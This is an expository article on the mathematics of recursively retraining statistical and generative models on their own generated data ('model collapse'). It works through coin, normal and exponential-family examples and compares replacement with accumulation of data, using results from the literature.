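# Recursive retraining on model-generated data: where the fitted parameters end up

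## What is recursive retraining, and what does it mean for a parameter to settle?

Recursive retraining means fitting a statistical model to data, drawing new data from the fitted model, fitting the next model to those new data, and repeating. The process matters in practice because language models and image generators are trained largely on text and pictures from the web, some of which earlier models produced. The mathematical question is what happens to the parameters, the numbers that define each fitted model, as the process repeats.

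### Ten tosses at a time

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, but nobody knows this. Ten tosses give six heads, so the natural estimate is 0.6. A computer then simulates ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. If seven are heads, the new estimate is 0.7, and the next ten tosses are simulated with that probability. The real coin is never tossed again, so nothing pulls the estimate back towards 0.5. If a batch ever comes up all heads, the estimate becomes 1 and stays there, because every later simulated toss is also heads. The chance of this happening in the next batch is about 3 percent when the estimate is 0.7 and about 35 percent when it is 0.9.

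Each round of retraining draws a batch of n data points from the current model and fits the next model to them. Let θ₀ be the true parameter, θ̂ₜ the estimate at round t, and T the number of rounds. Real data come from the true distribution, and generated (or synthetic) data come from a fitted model. The true distribution counts as model zero, as in *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025), so round 1 draws the real data. In the coin example, θ₀ = 0.5, θ̂₁ = 0.6 and θ̂₂ = 0.7.

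Estimating a coin's bias as 0.6 after six heads in ten tosses is an example of maximum likelihood, the rule that picks the parameter under which the observed data are most probable. A particular sequence with six heads and four tails has probability 0.00119 if the bias is 0.6 and 0.00098 if it is 0.5, and the probability is highest at 0.6. The order of the tosses doesn't affect this calculation. The share of heads is a sufficient statistic, an average that contains all the information in the data about the parameter. For a normal distribution, the sufficient statistics are the average of the data and the average of their squares.

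Normal, binomial, Poisson and many other textbook distributions belong to what statisticians call exponential families, whose densities all have the form

p(y | η) = h(y) exp(η·T(y) − A(η)).

Here η is the parameter, T(y) is the sufficient statistic (unrelated to the number of rounds, T), h(y) does not depend on η, and A(η) makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximum likelihood in such a family picks the parameter that makes the expected value of the sufficient statistic equal to its observed average. Retraining therefore reduces to a sequence of averages, each a noisy copy of an earlier one.

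Three quantities describe how good an estimate is. Bias is the difference between the truth and the estimate's average over many imagined repetitions of the experiment. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters around that average. Mean squared error is the expected squared distance from the truth, and equals the squared bias plus the variance. The share of heads in ten real tosses of a fair coin has no bias and a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025, which is a standard deviation of about 0.16. Maximum likelihood estimates can be biased. For a normal distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance, which is 10 percent too low for ten data points.

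The coin estimate also stays unbiased at every later round. If the whole chain were run a million times, the average of θ̂ₜ at round 50 would still be close to 0.5, even though nearly every run would be at 0 or 1 by then. These values are absorbing states, which the process can reach but never leave. The estimate is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) shows that the averages of the sufficient statistics form a martingale when each model in an exponential family is trained only on data from the model before it.

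### The price of one extra round

*One Step to Efficient Synthetic Data* (Awan and Cai, 2020), a paper on privacy, described the loss of precision from a single refit before it became a concern for language models. Agencies that cannot publish confidential records sometimes publish simulated ones, drawn from a model fitted to the originals. Suppose the n originals come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1. Their average has variance 1/n. If the agency draws n simulated records from the fitted model, the average of those has variance 2/n, because it includes the error of the first fit plus a new error of the same size. For estimating the mean, the n simulated records are therefore only as informative as n/2 originals.

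Awan and Cai then proved this for parametric models in general. An estimator is efficient if its variance approaches 1/(n·I) for large n, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much information one observation carries about the parameter. Refitting an efficient estimator to generated data doubles its large-sample variance. More data shrink both variances but don't change their ratio. The distributions of the full real and simulated samples also never converge. In the normal example, the Hellinger distance between them, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is about 0.17 for every n. Someone who knew the true mean could therefore always devise a test that separates real from simulated samples better than chance.

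The coin follows nearly the same rule. Its variance rises from 0.025 to 0.0475 rather than 0.05, because tosses of a biased coin vary slightly less. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, credit Awan and Cai as forerunners and extend the argument to later rounds. If every model learns only from its predecessor, the large-sample variance at round T is T times the variance at round 1.

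### Which data each model sees

That factor of T depends on throwing the old data away. Under replacement, which Dey and Donoho call "discard", each model learns only from data that the previous model generated. Under accumulation, which they call "augment", each round adds a new batch to all the earlier data, so the original real data stay in the pool but make up only 1/T of the total after T rounds of equal size. Either workflow can also include fresh real data, meaning real data first added after round 1. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studies an intermediate case in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random subset of constant size, on the grounds that computing budgets may not grow as fast as the web.

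The table gives the exact standard deviation of the coin estimate around the true value of 0.5. In every case, round 1 consists of ten real tosses, and each later round adds ten more tosses.

| Data used from round 2 on | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit | Fate of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: only ten tosses from the latest model | 0.158 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Sticks at 0 or 1 |
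| Accumulation: all earlier tosses plus ten from the latest model | 0.158 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.198 | Settles at a random value |
| Five fresh real tosses and five generated ones, old tosses discarded | 0.158 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | Never stops moving |
| Five fresh real tosses and five generated ones, old tosses kept | 0.158 | 0.089 | 0.037 | 0 | Converges to 0.5 |

These are the four kinds of outcome that matter for fitted parameters in general. Replacement drives the coin to a degenerate value, where the model can produce only one result. Accumulation gives a random but finite limit. Each new batch is a smaller fraction of the pool, so the estimate moves less and less and settles at a value that depends on chance in the early rounds. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove a matching result for normal distributions in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With accumulation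 and no fresh real data, the mean squared error of the fitted mean stays between its round-1 value and twice that value.

When fresh tosses arrive but old ones are discarded, the estimate reaches a stationary distribution, a spread of values that another round leaves unchanged. The figure of 0.177 is close to the 0.198 for accumulation, but here the estimate keeps fluctuating and passing near the true value, so averaging it over many rounds would recover 0.5. Under accumulation the estimate has stopped moving, and more rounds give no further information about the real coin.

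The coin's estimated bias converges to the true value only when each round adds fresh real data to a pool that keeps the old data. Turgeman and Tirer show that for normal distributions, any fixed positive share of fresh real data is enough, as long as the old data are kept.

A sequence of models can settle on a definite result that is wrong. The coin example has only sampling error, but larger models have other errors too, and some of these push in the same direction every time. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) considers image generators that turn noise into pictures step by step, with a constant share of fresh real data in every round. It identifies four sources of error and finds that one of them alone produces a progressive drift away from the real distribution.

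### Many data or many rounds

Papers on this subject often seem to contradict each other because one lets the sample size grow and another lets the rounds run on. Under replacement the variance of the coin estimate after T rounds is

θ₀(1 − θ₀) × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^T].

If T is fixed and n goes to infinity, the bracket is roughly T/n, which shrinks to zero, so the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true value. But if n is fixed and T goes to infinity, the bracket goes to 1 and the estimate is certain to degenerate. In practice, the outcome depends on the size of T relative to n. With 1,000 tosses per batch, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.05 after ten rounds and 0.40 after a thousand. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds a similar timescale for normal distributions, whose fitted standard deviation falls to zero in roughly n rounds under replacement.

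Barzilai and Shamir object that Dey and Donoho's theorems fix the number of rounds, T, before letting n grow. Real data's share of the accumulated pool is then 1/T however large n becomes, so the theorems cannot show what happens as that share vanishes. Barzilai and Shamir's own theorem covers n and T jointly. It assumes accumulation, standard smoothness conditions, and an n at least of the order of a power of log T. The estimate then stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the truth with high probability, and T does not appear in the bound. The requirement on n is mild, since the logarithm of a million is only about 14, although the theorem also contains unspecified constants.

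Turgeman and Tirer point out that for any fixed n the condition fails once T is large enough, so the theorem covers only finitely many rounds. Their own analysis fixes the batch size and lets the number of rounds go to infinity. In that setting, accumulation without fresh real data does not reach the truth. Both results can hold, as the accumulating coin shows. Its limiting standard deviation is 0.198 with ten tosses a round and 0.020 with a thousand. This limit is positive for every n but goes to zero as n grows. Any claim of consistency is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which quantity goes to infinity.

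### What "model collapse" refers to

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), three years after Awan and Cai's result. It refers to a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution; by late collapse, its distribution looks little like the original and often has very small variance. They identify finite sampling as the primary cause, and its effect disappears as the sample size goes to infinity.

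Later authors used the same name with different meanings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use, many of them only implicit. Their appendix applies all eight to ordinary linear regression, where each fitted line generates new response values for the next fit and the amount of noise stays fixed. Their conclusions under each definition are as follows.

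| Model collapse means that... | Accumulation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| error on real data rises catastrophically | no | yes |
| error on real data rises at all | yes | yes |
| error on real data grows without bound | no | yes |
| the variance of the fitted distribution goes to zero | no | no |
| the scaling law changes (how fast error falls with more data) | yes | yes |
| whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | no | no |
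| rare real data vanish | no | no |
| data appear that the real distribution could not produce | no | no |

Most of the theory concerns just two of these senses, loss of variety in the fitted model and error that grows without bound. Neither implies the other. The coin under replacement loses all its variety, but its mean squared error can never exceed 0.25, because the average of the estimates stays at 0.5 and every estimate lies between 0 and 1. In regression under replacement, the error grows without bound while the noise around the line, and hence the variety of the output, stays the same. A normal distribution under replacement shows both effects, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

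Because "model collapse" has so many meanings, two papers can agree on every equation and still reach opposite verdicts. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that accumulation avoids collapse because the error stays bounded. Turgeman and Tirer accept that the error stays bounded, but they count collapse as avoided only when the estimates converge to the truth, which does not happen under accumulation without fresh real data. The mean squared error of the accumulating coin rises from 0.025 to 0.039 and stops there, which is collapse if any lasting error counts but not if the error must diverge. Kazdan and colleagues reserve the word for deterioration that leaves a model useless, so they would presumably also say that the coin has not collapsed.

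Two papers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same experimental result. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) retrained an image generator on a growing pool of data that included its own pictures of faces. The standard measure of distance from real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues reported this as collapse because quality had dropped. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* cites the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because quality stopped dropping.

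## What happens when each model sees only its predecessor's output?

Under replacement, a model learns about the real data only through the previous model's output, so no later batch can restore information that an earlier one lost. Short calculations for a coin and a normal distribution show how the loss proceeds.

### A coin tossed in batches of 100

Suppose the coin now lands heads with probability 0.2 and each batch has 100 tosses. The number of heads at round t depends on the past only through the latest estimate:

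nθ̂ₜ ~ Binomial(n, θ̂ₜ₋₁).

The count is always a whole number from 0 to 100. From any value in between, the next batch has at least a fixed positive chance of coming up all heads or all tails. Over endless rounds, the fitted probability therefore ends at 0 or 1 in every run.

The martingale property keeps the average estimate over many runs at 0.2. Since each run eventually ends at 0 or 1, a fifth of them must end at 1 and the rest at 0. A coin that originally landed mostly tails therefore has a probability of 0.8 of becoming one that always lands tails, and 0.2 of becoming one that always lands heads.

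The product θ̂(1 − θ̂) is a convenient measure of the variety left in the model. It is half the chance that two tosses from the model differ. If the current estimate is p, the next estimate has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, so its expected square is p² + p(1 − p)/n. Subtracting this from the mean gives the expected variety after one more round:

p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = (1 − 1/n) p(1 − p).

With 100 tosses per batch, each round removes 1 percent of the remaining variety on average, and half of it is gone after 69 rounds. The lost variety reappears as differences between runs. At every round, the expected variety within a model and the variance of the estimate across runs add up to θ₀(1 − θ₀), which is 0.16 here. This total is all within the model at the start and evenly split after 69 rounds. In the end, each model produces only one outcome, and all the variation is between runs.

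By a standard approximation, a run takes roughly −2n[θ₀ ln θ₀ + (1 − θ₀) ln(1 − θ₀)] rounds on average to stick. This is about 100 rounds for the 0.2 coin and 139 for a fair one, and it doubles if the batch size doubles.

Shumailov and colleagues extend the absorbing-state argument beyond coins by noting that computers store numbers with finite precision, so any model has only finitely many possible parameter values. They argue that sampling errors must eventually lead the model to a state where it produces a single output. The argument applies only to models that can put all their probability on one outcome, and it doesn't show how long this takes.

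### Genetic drift

Population geneticists have studied the coin recursion since the work of Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright in the 1920s and 1930s, and they call it the Wright-Fisher model. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* describes it as drawing from a bag of beans. Each draw picks a gene at random from the current generation, puts a copy in the next generation, and returns the original to the bag. The draws continue until the new generation is as large as the old one. The coin's next batch arises in the same way, with heads and tails as two variants of a gene. Biologists call the resulting random change in frequencies genetic drift, and say a variant has reached fixation when it has displaced all the others.

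*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that refitting word frequencies under full replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, is exactly Wright-Fisher drift. Nothing in this process favours one word over another. Rare words disappear because random fluctuations can take a small count to zero, much as rare surnames die out in a small village.

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) described this link between genetics and model collapse as largely overlooked. The genetic formulas apply to model collapse without change. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) simulated a model that stores the frequencies of many separate items. The model's variety, measured as the chance that two random items differ, followed the factor (1 − 1/n)ᵗ to within 0.5 percent. This factor does not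 depend on the number of items.

### How long a rare word lasts

Suppose a word appears k times in a real corpus of n words, and the model generates the next corpus by drawing n words independently at their observed frequencies. The next corpus omits the word with probability (1 − k/n)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵏ when k is much smaller than n. A word that appears once has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the next round. A word that appears ten times has a chance of only about 1 in 22,000, but its count may drift down over many rounds until one round omits it.

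Each copy in one corpus leaves a random number of copies in the next, one on average. Following these lines of descent gives the chance that the word is still present t rounds after the real corpus:

1 − exp(−k gₜ), where g₁ = 1 and gₜ = 1 − exp(−gₜ₋₁).

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* proves that this expression is a lower bound, and nearly exact for rare words. It also shows that gₜ lies between 1/t and 3/t. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) approximate the random jumps by a continuous process and obtain 2/t, which is close to the recursion's value when t is large. The table gives the recursion's values.

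| Copies in the real corpus | Present 10 rounds later | Present 100 rounds later | Present 1,000 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

A word that starts with ten times as many copies lasts roughly ten times as many rounds, regardless of the corpus size n. Words that survive also become more common. Of the words that start with one copy, about 2 percent remain after 100 rounds. The average count over all runs, including those in which the word disappeared, is still one, so the survivors average about 52 copies.

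*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* concludes from such figures that forgetting takes a long time, which is true for words that occur hundreds of times. But a large share of the distinct words in ordinary text occur only once, and the table shows that five in six of those would be gone after ten rounds.

In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied total collapse, their term for the vocabulary shrinking to a single word. They show that the last surviving word is word i with probability pᵢ, its share in the original distribution, just as the 0.2 coin ends on heads in a fifth of all runs. They also prove a lower bound of order n rounds and an upper bound of order n² on the time to total collapse. For the 0.2 coin with n = 100, the bounds are 64 and 3,169 rounds, while the approximation above gives about 100. Their simulations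 also suggest that the true time grows roughly in proportion to n.

Bounds on total collapse give little information about individual words. For a word with ten copies in a corpus of a million, applying Seddik and colleagues' result to that word against all others puts its chance of surviving 100 rounds between 0.00004 and 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* gives lower and upper bounds that both round to 0.18. The two papers also differ in tone. Seddik and colleagues describe collapse as relatively fast because (1 − 1/n)ᵗ is exponential in t, but its time constant is n rounds, which makes the decay very slow for a corpus of millions of words.

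Seddik and colleagues give a good reason to expect faster losses in language models. A language model estimates the probability of the next word given the preceding ones, so the relevant sample size is the number of times those preceding words occur together in the corpus. A corpus of a billion words may contain a particular five-word phrase only three times. The estimated probabilities for the word after that phrase then drift as if the sample size were 3, even though every word in the phrase is common.

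Riis illustrates this with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. In each of ten rounds, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, generated 120,000 words or other tokens and then learned from them. As rare contexts disappeared, the model had to predict from fewer preceding words, and its prose became more generic. A model can lose distinctive combinations of words even if it keeps the words.

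Benati and colleagues measured how many rounds pass before any item disappears. In simulations with 100 items and a million draws per round, this took 45.6 rounds on average, against a predicted 46.4. They then trained a small neural network on sequences with 30 possible states and retrained it on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples per round. Over 100 repetitions, the first state vanished after 311 rounds on average, and the distribution of these times closely matched the formula, which has no adjustable parameters. Sampling noise accounted for nearly all of the loss of states in that network. However, the task was small enough for the network to learn well, which favours a theory that ignores every other source of error.

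### A normal distribution with a known spread

A normal distribution has no smallest unit like a single toss, and its mean can wander without limit. Suppose the modeller knows that the variance is 1 and estimates only the mean. As with Awan and Cai's simulated records, each round adds an independent error with variance 1/n. The estimate therefore performs a random walk, and after T rounds its mean squared error is

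1/n + 1/n + ... + 1/n = T/n.

With n = 100, the standard error of the mean is 0.1 after the fit to the real data, 1 after 100 rounds and 3.2 after 1,000. The model still produces data with the right spread, but centred on the wrong value. The random walk never settles. It will cross the true value repeatedly, at ever longer intervals, and a modeller without real data could not tell when it does.

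### Estimating the spread as well

If the modeller also estimates the variance, a batch that happens to have a small spread gives a model with a small variance, which generates another batch with a small spread. Each new error is proportional to the remaining spread, so errors in the variance multiply instead of adding.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, isolate this effect by treating the mean as known. The variance estimate is then the average squared distance from the mean, which is unbiased. Each round multiplies the current variance by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. Their theorem makes two statements about what follows as T goes to infinity with n fixed. For any positive threshold, however small, the probability that the estimated variance lies below it goes to 1. Yet the mean squared error of the estimate is

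[(1 + 2/n)^T − 1] σ⁴,

which grows without bound.

Both statements can be true because a rise and a fall of the same percentage don't cancel out. With n = 100, the random factor has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A rise of 14 percent followed by a fall of 14 percent leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance, even though the two factors average exactly 1. A typical run therefore loses about 1 percent of its variance per round, or about 1/n in general. The average over all runs stays at the true value because the variance becomes enormous in a few runs with many rises in a row.

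The mean squared error follows from the same factors. Each factor has mean 1 and variance 2/n, so its expected square is 1 + 2/n. The rounds are independent, so the expected square of the variance estimate after T rounds is (1 + 2/n)^T σ⁴. Subtracting σ⁴, the square of the true variance, gives the mean squared error.

After 1,000 rounds with n = 100 and a true variance of 1, the figures are extreme:

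- The median run has a variance of about 0.00004, which is a standard deviation of 0.007.
- About 94 percent of runs have a variance below 0.05, and only 1.3 percent have one above the true value.
- The average variance over all runs is still exactly 1. Half of this average comes from about four runs in a million, whose variances exceed 20,000.
- The mean squared error is 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 400 million. It comes almost entirely from runs so rare that no simulation would ever contain one.

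Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with n = 100. The share of runs with a variance below 0.05 rose from about 10 percent after 100 rounds to over 70 percent after 500. After 500 rounds, the largest variance exceeded 10,000 and the estimated mean squared error exceeded 12,000. Most of that estimate must come from a single run, because a variance of 10,000 has a squared error of about 100 million, which adds about 10,000 to the average over 10,000 runs. The formula gives a true mean squared error of about 20,000.

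Xu and colleagues argue that collapse should therefore refer to what probably happens in one chain of models, because a developer trains one chain and never sees the average over many. The example supports them, because a developer who judged the danger by mean squared error would expect far too much variety, when the chain will almost certainly end up with hardly any.

The timescale of roughly n rounds from *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* is easy to misread, because the spread does not suddenly reach zero at round n. In a typical run the standard deviation halves about every 1.4n rounds, so with n = 100 it takes about 140 rounds to halve and over 900 to fall to 1 percent of its original value. The paper's theorem, for the case where the mean is unknown too, bounds the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after t generated rounds by

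(σ₁/ε) exp(−t/(4n − 1)),

where σ₁ is the standard deviation fitted to the real data. The bound establishes that the time is at most proportional to n, but it is loose. For n = 100, t = 1,000, σ₁ = 1 and ε = 0.1 it gives 82 percent, and the actual probability is about 11 percent. The paper finds a similar rate for an equal mixture of two normal distributions, using a close approximation to maximum likelihood.

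### Where the mean stops

Each round moves the mean by a random amount proportional to the current standard deviation divided by √n. As the standard deviation goes to zero, these steps shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, and the mean converges. The model then generates nearly identical data points, all close to a value set by chance in the early rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues prove this collapse for data in any number of dimensions, even when the original data are not normal. They assume a constant batch size and unbiased estimates of the mean and variance. With probability 1 the fitted variance goes to zero, but the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted and the original distribution goes to infinity. For two normal distributions in one dimension, the square of this distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

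The expected distance diverges even though every mean eventually freezes, again because of a small number of extreme runs. For large n, half of all runs freeze within about 0.8 true standard deviations of the true mean. In rare runs, however, the variance becomes enormous before it shrinks, and the mean moves far from the true mean. Averaged over all runs, the squared error of the mean after T rounds is still Tσ²/n, as if the variance were known. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (2024) gives the matching formula for a single data point generated after T rounds. Its variance over all possible runs is σ²(1 + T/n), where the 1 comes from the average spread of the fitted models and T/n from the wandering mean.

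The assumption of unbiased estimates matters here because even a small bias accumulates over many rounds. Dividing the sum of squared distances from the sample mean by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias of the maximum likelihood estimate. For a single fit with n = 100, the difference is only 1 percent. The table shows the effect over many rounds for a true variance of 1.

| Variance in each fit | Mean squared error of the mean, round 100 | Round 1,000 | Median fitted standard deviation, round 100 | Round 1,000 |
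|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated, dividing by n − 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Estimated, dividing by n | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

Under maximum likelihood the expected variance shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/n each round. The steps of the mean then add up to a squared error of

σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)^T],

which can never exceed σ². This has the same form as the variance of the coin estimate, and for the same reason: the spread that the models lose turns into differences between the means of different runs, and the total stays at σ². The mean squared error of the variance estimate no longer explodes either, and it approaches σ⁴. The expected squared Wasserstein distance levels off at 2σ² instead of going to infinity.

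A retrained normal distribution loses variety whether the modeller estimates the variance by dividing by n or by n − 1, but its average error grows without bound only with n − 1, the unbiased estimate. Maximum likelihood, which divides by n, loses variety about twice as fast in a typical run but avoids the rare runs with very large errors. Claims that the distribution drifts arbitrarily far from the truth are therefore correct only for unbiased estimates.

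### Which error does more damage?

The model moves away from the true distribution both because its mean drifts and because its variance shrinks toward zero. Papers have disagreed about which effect matters more. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) shows that they contribute equally to the total loss of information. The model therefore degrades twice as fast when the variance is estimated as when it is known.

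A rough calculation shows where the equality comes from. Statisticians often measure lost information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. For two normal distributions that differ only slightly, it is approximately

(μ̂ − μ)²/(2σ²) + (σ̂² − σ²)²/(4σ⁴).

While T is much smaller than n, the expected squared error is about σ²T/n for the mean and 2σ⁴T/n for the variance. The mean and variance terms then each come to T/(2n), which is 0.05 after ten rounds with batches of 100.

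A shifted mean is easier to notice than a narrower spread, because anyone with a few real data points can check the average of the output. A slightly narrower spread doesn't change the average, and the typical output still looks normal. The ICML paper calls variance contraction a "silent killer" for this reason. It also proves that no other estimator can fundamentally improve on the rate of loss, so a cleverer fitting method would not solve the problem.

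### Do larger batches help?

A developer without any real data can still choose how much data to generate. Every error so far came from finite batches, so training the next model on a larger batch reproduces the current model's parameters more accurately, but it cannot correct the error of the first fit.

For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, let round 1 use n real data points and let round t + 1 use nₜ = cₜn generated ones. Each round adds an error with variance 1/nₜ, so after T rounds the mean squared error is

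(1/n)(1 + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + ... + 1/c_{T−1}).

The error stays bounded as T goes to infinity only if this sum converges. The sum diverges if the batch size is constant, and also if it grows linearly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite limit. It converges if the batch size grows as any power of t greater than 1, such as t^1.1. The table uses n = 100.

| Batch size for round t + 1 | Error after 21 rounds | Error as rounds go to infinity | Batch size at round 21 |
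|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.210 | Unbounded | 100 |
| t × n | 0.046 | Unbounded | 2,000 |
| t² × n | 0.026 | 0.026 | 40,000 |
| 2ᵗ × n | 0.020 | 0.020 | About 105 million |

The real data alone give an error of 0.010. Doubling the batch each time brings the limit to 2/n, twice that error, as Xu and colleagues point out. But doubling requires an impractical amount of data, and quadratic growth keeps the error almost as low with a tiny fraction of the data.

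Although linear growth eventually fails, it is adequate for any realistic number of rounds because its error grows with the logarithm of T. With n = 100, the error would take more than 10⁴² rounds to reach 1. A constant batch is also adequate if it is large enough and the number of rounds is known in advance. With generated batches 100 times the size of the real one, the error after 101 rounds is again 2/n.

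Growing batches preserve the coin's variety in the same way. Its expected variety is multiplied by 1 − 1/nₜ each round, and the product of these factors stays above zero exactly when the sum of 1/nₜ converges. If batches start at 100 and double every round, the coin keeps 98 percent of its expected variety indefinitely. A single run then usually settles at a random value near 0.2 instead of reaching 0 or 1.

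Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues noted in 2023 that faster-than-linear growth keeps the error bounded for a normal distribution. Xu and colleagues extend this to any unbiased estimator that is about equally reliable for all parameter values and whose error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Their result takes T to infinity first and then n, the size of the original real sample. For any fixed n, the final estimate is still off by a random amount that goes to zero only as n grows, because larger generated batches preserve the information in the real data but add none.

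An individual run can still improve by luck, since a random error sometimes pushes the estimate back towards the truth. Xu and colleagues calculate how often this happens. For the mean of a normal distribution with batches of constant size, the round-2 estimate is closer to the truth than the round-1 estimate with probability 0.35. The probability of beating the round-1 estimate falls to 0.19 at round 10 and 0.06 at round 100. These figures don't depend on n, and the probability stays below one half under any schedule. It also falls quickly as the number of parameters grows. With 100 independent means, the chance that the overall error is smaller at round 2 than at round 1 is about one in a million.

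### Errors that push the same way every round

All the schedules above rely on errors that partly cancel. Random errors of size e add up to about e√T after T rounds because some are positive and others negative. A bias b in a fixed direction adds up to bT, so even a small bias can add up to more than much larger random errors if the chain is long enough.

Xu and colleagues compare two ways to estimate a mean from 200 generated points. One uses only the first 100 points and is unbiased. The other averages all 200 but adds 1/√200, about 0.07, to their mean. After one round, both have a mean squared error of 0.01 per coordinate. After 100 rounds, the error is 1 for the unbiased estimate and 50.5 for the biased one, of which 50 comes from accumulated bias and 0.5 from random error. A developer who tested only a single round could not tell which method is safe to repeat.

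Bias also changes how fast the batches must grow. If the bias shrinks like 1/n, as it does for most maximum likelihood estimates, any growth faster than linear is still enough. If it shrinks only like 1/√n, as in the example, the batches must grow faster than t². In general, a bias of order n^−ρ with ρ below 1 requires growth faster than t^(1/ρ). If the bias doesn't shrink with sample size, no schedule prevents collapse.

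Whether an estimate is biased depends partly on which parameter is being estimated. For waiting times with an exponential distribution, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the mean wait. The estimated rate of events is one divided by that average, and Xu and colleagues give its bias as θ/(n − 1), where θ is the true rate. The fitted model and its future output are the same whichever parameter is used, so a bias in the rate doesn't by itself add a new cause of collapse. A small bias can even remove an explosion in average error, as in the earlier example of the normal distribution's variance.

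Neural networks have larger biases than these, and their biases can either slow or speed up the loss of variety. Gilestro ran several kinds of network through the replacement loop and compared them with pure drift. Two sequence generators gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than under pure drift, but they also kept producing spurious items. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than under pure drift. Trained on pictures of handwritten digits and then on its own output, it went from thirty distinct types of image to one within fifteen rounds.

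Gilestro reproduces each departure by adding a single adjustment to the Wright-Fisher model. For the networks that collapse too fast, the adjustment exaggerates frequency differences at each round. The adjustment for those that collapse too slowly mixes in a little probability for every item, which corresponds to mutation in biology. An item that has vanished can then return, so the states in which only one item remains are no longer absorbing.

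## What do models converge to in general, and can a prior or one outside data point change it?

Under replacement, the coin sticks at one outcome, the mean of the normal distribution with a known variance wanders forever, and the normal distribution with an estimated variance shrinks towards a point. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi, *Physical Review Letters*, 2026) covers many such cases with one theory of exponential families. The theory describes where the parameters can end up and how fast they get there, and it implies that a prior, or a single outside data point in every round, can change the outcome.

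### What a refit preserves

In the general form p(y | η) = h(y) exp(η·T(y) − A(η)), η is the natural parameter. For a coin with y = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, T(y) is y, and η is ln(θ/(1 − θ)), where θ is the probability of heads. A coin with θ = 0.6 has η = 0.41, one with θ = 0.99 has η = 4.6, and one that always lands heads has η = ∞. The Poisson distribution describes counts, such as the number of calls in an hour, and its η is the logarithm of the mean count, so a model that only produces zeros has η = −∞. In both families, a model becomes degenerate when its natural parameter goes to plus or minus infinity.

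The slope of A(η) is the expected value of T(y), and its curvature is the variance of T(y). That variance is also the Fisher information about η. With several parameters, the Fisher information becomes a matrix J(η) of the variances and covariances of the sufficient statistics.

When h(y) is constant, the fitted distribution has the largest entropy (a measure of variety) of all distributions with the same averages of T(y). A refit thus keeps those averages from the data and makes everything else as varied as they allow. Mixtures of normal distributions and most neural networks are not exponential families, so refitting them preserves something more complicated.

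### Where the averages can stop

Under maximum likelihood, the averages of the sufficient statistics form a martingale, so they must converge if the statistics are bounded. They can only converge to a point where another batch would produce no sampling error. At such a point, every generated data point has the same value of T(y), so the state is absorbing.

*Lost in Retraining* illustrates this with the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each data point is a configuration of N spins, and each spin is +1 or −1. In the simplest version the spins are independent and share one parameter, which sets how strongly they favour +1. The sufficient statistic is the sum of the spins. Fitting M configurations is then the same as fitting a coin to NM tosses, and the model ends with all spins up or all spins down. If the average sum in the starting data is S₀, the probability of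 ending with all spins up is

(S₀ + N) / (2N).

For ten spins and a starting average sum of 2, the final sum is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected final sum is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, as the martingale property requires. Simulations with ten spins and 200 runs for each starting value followed the formula.

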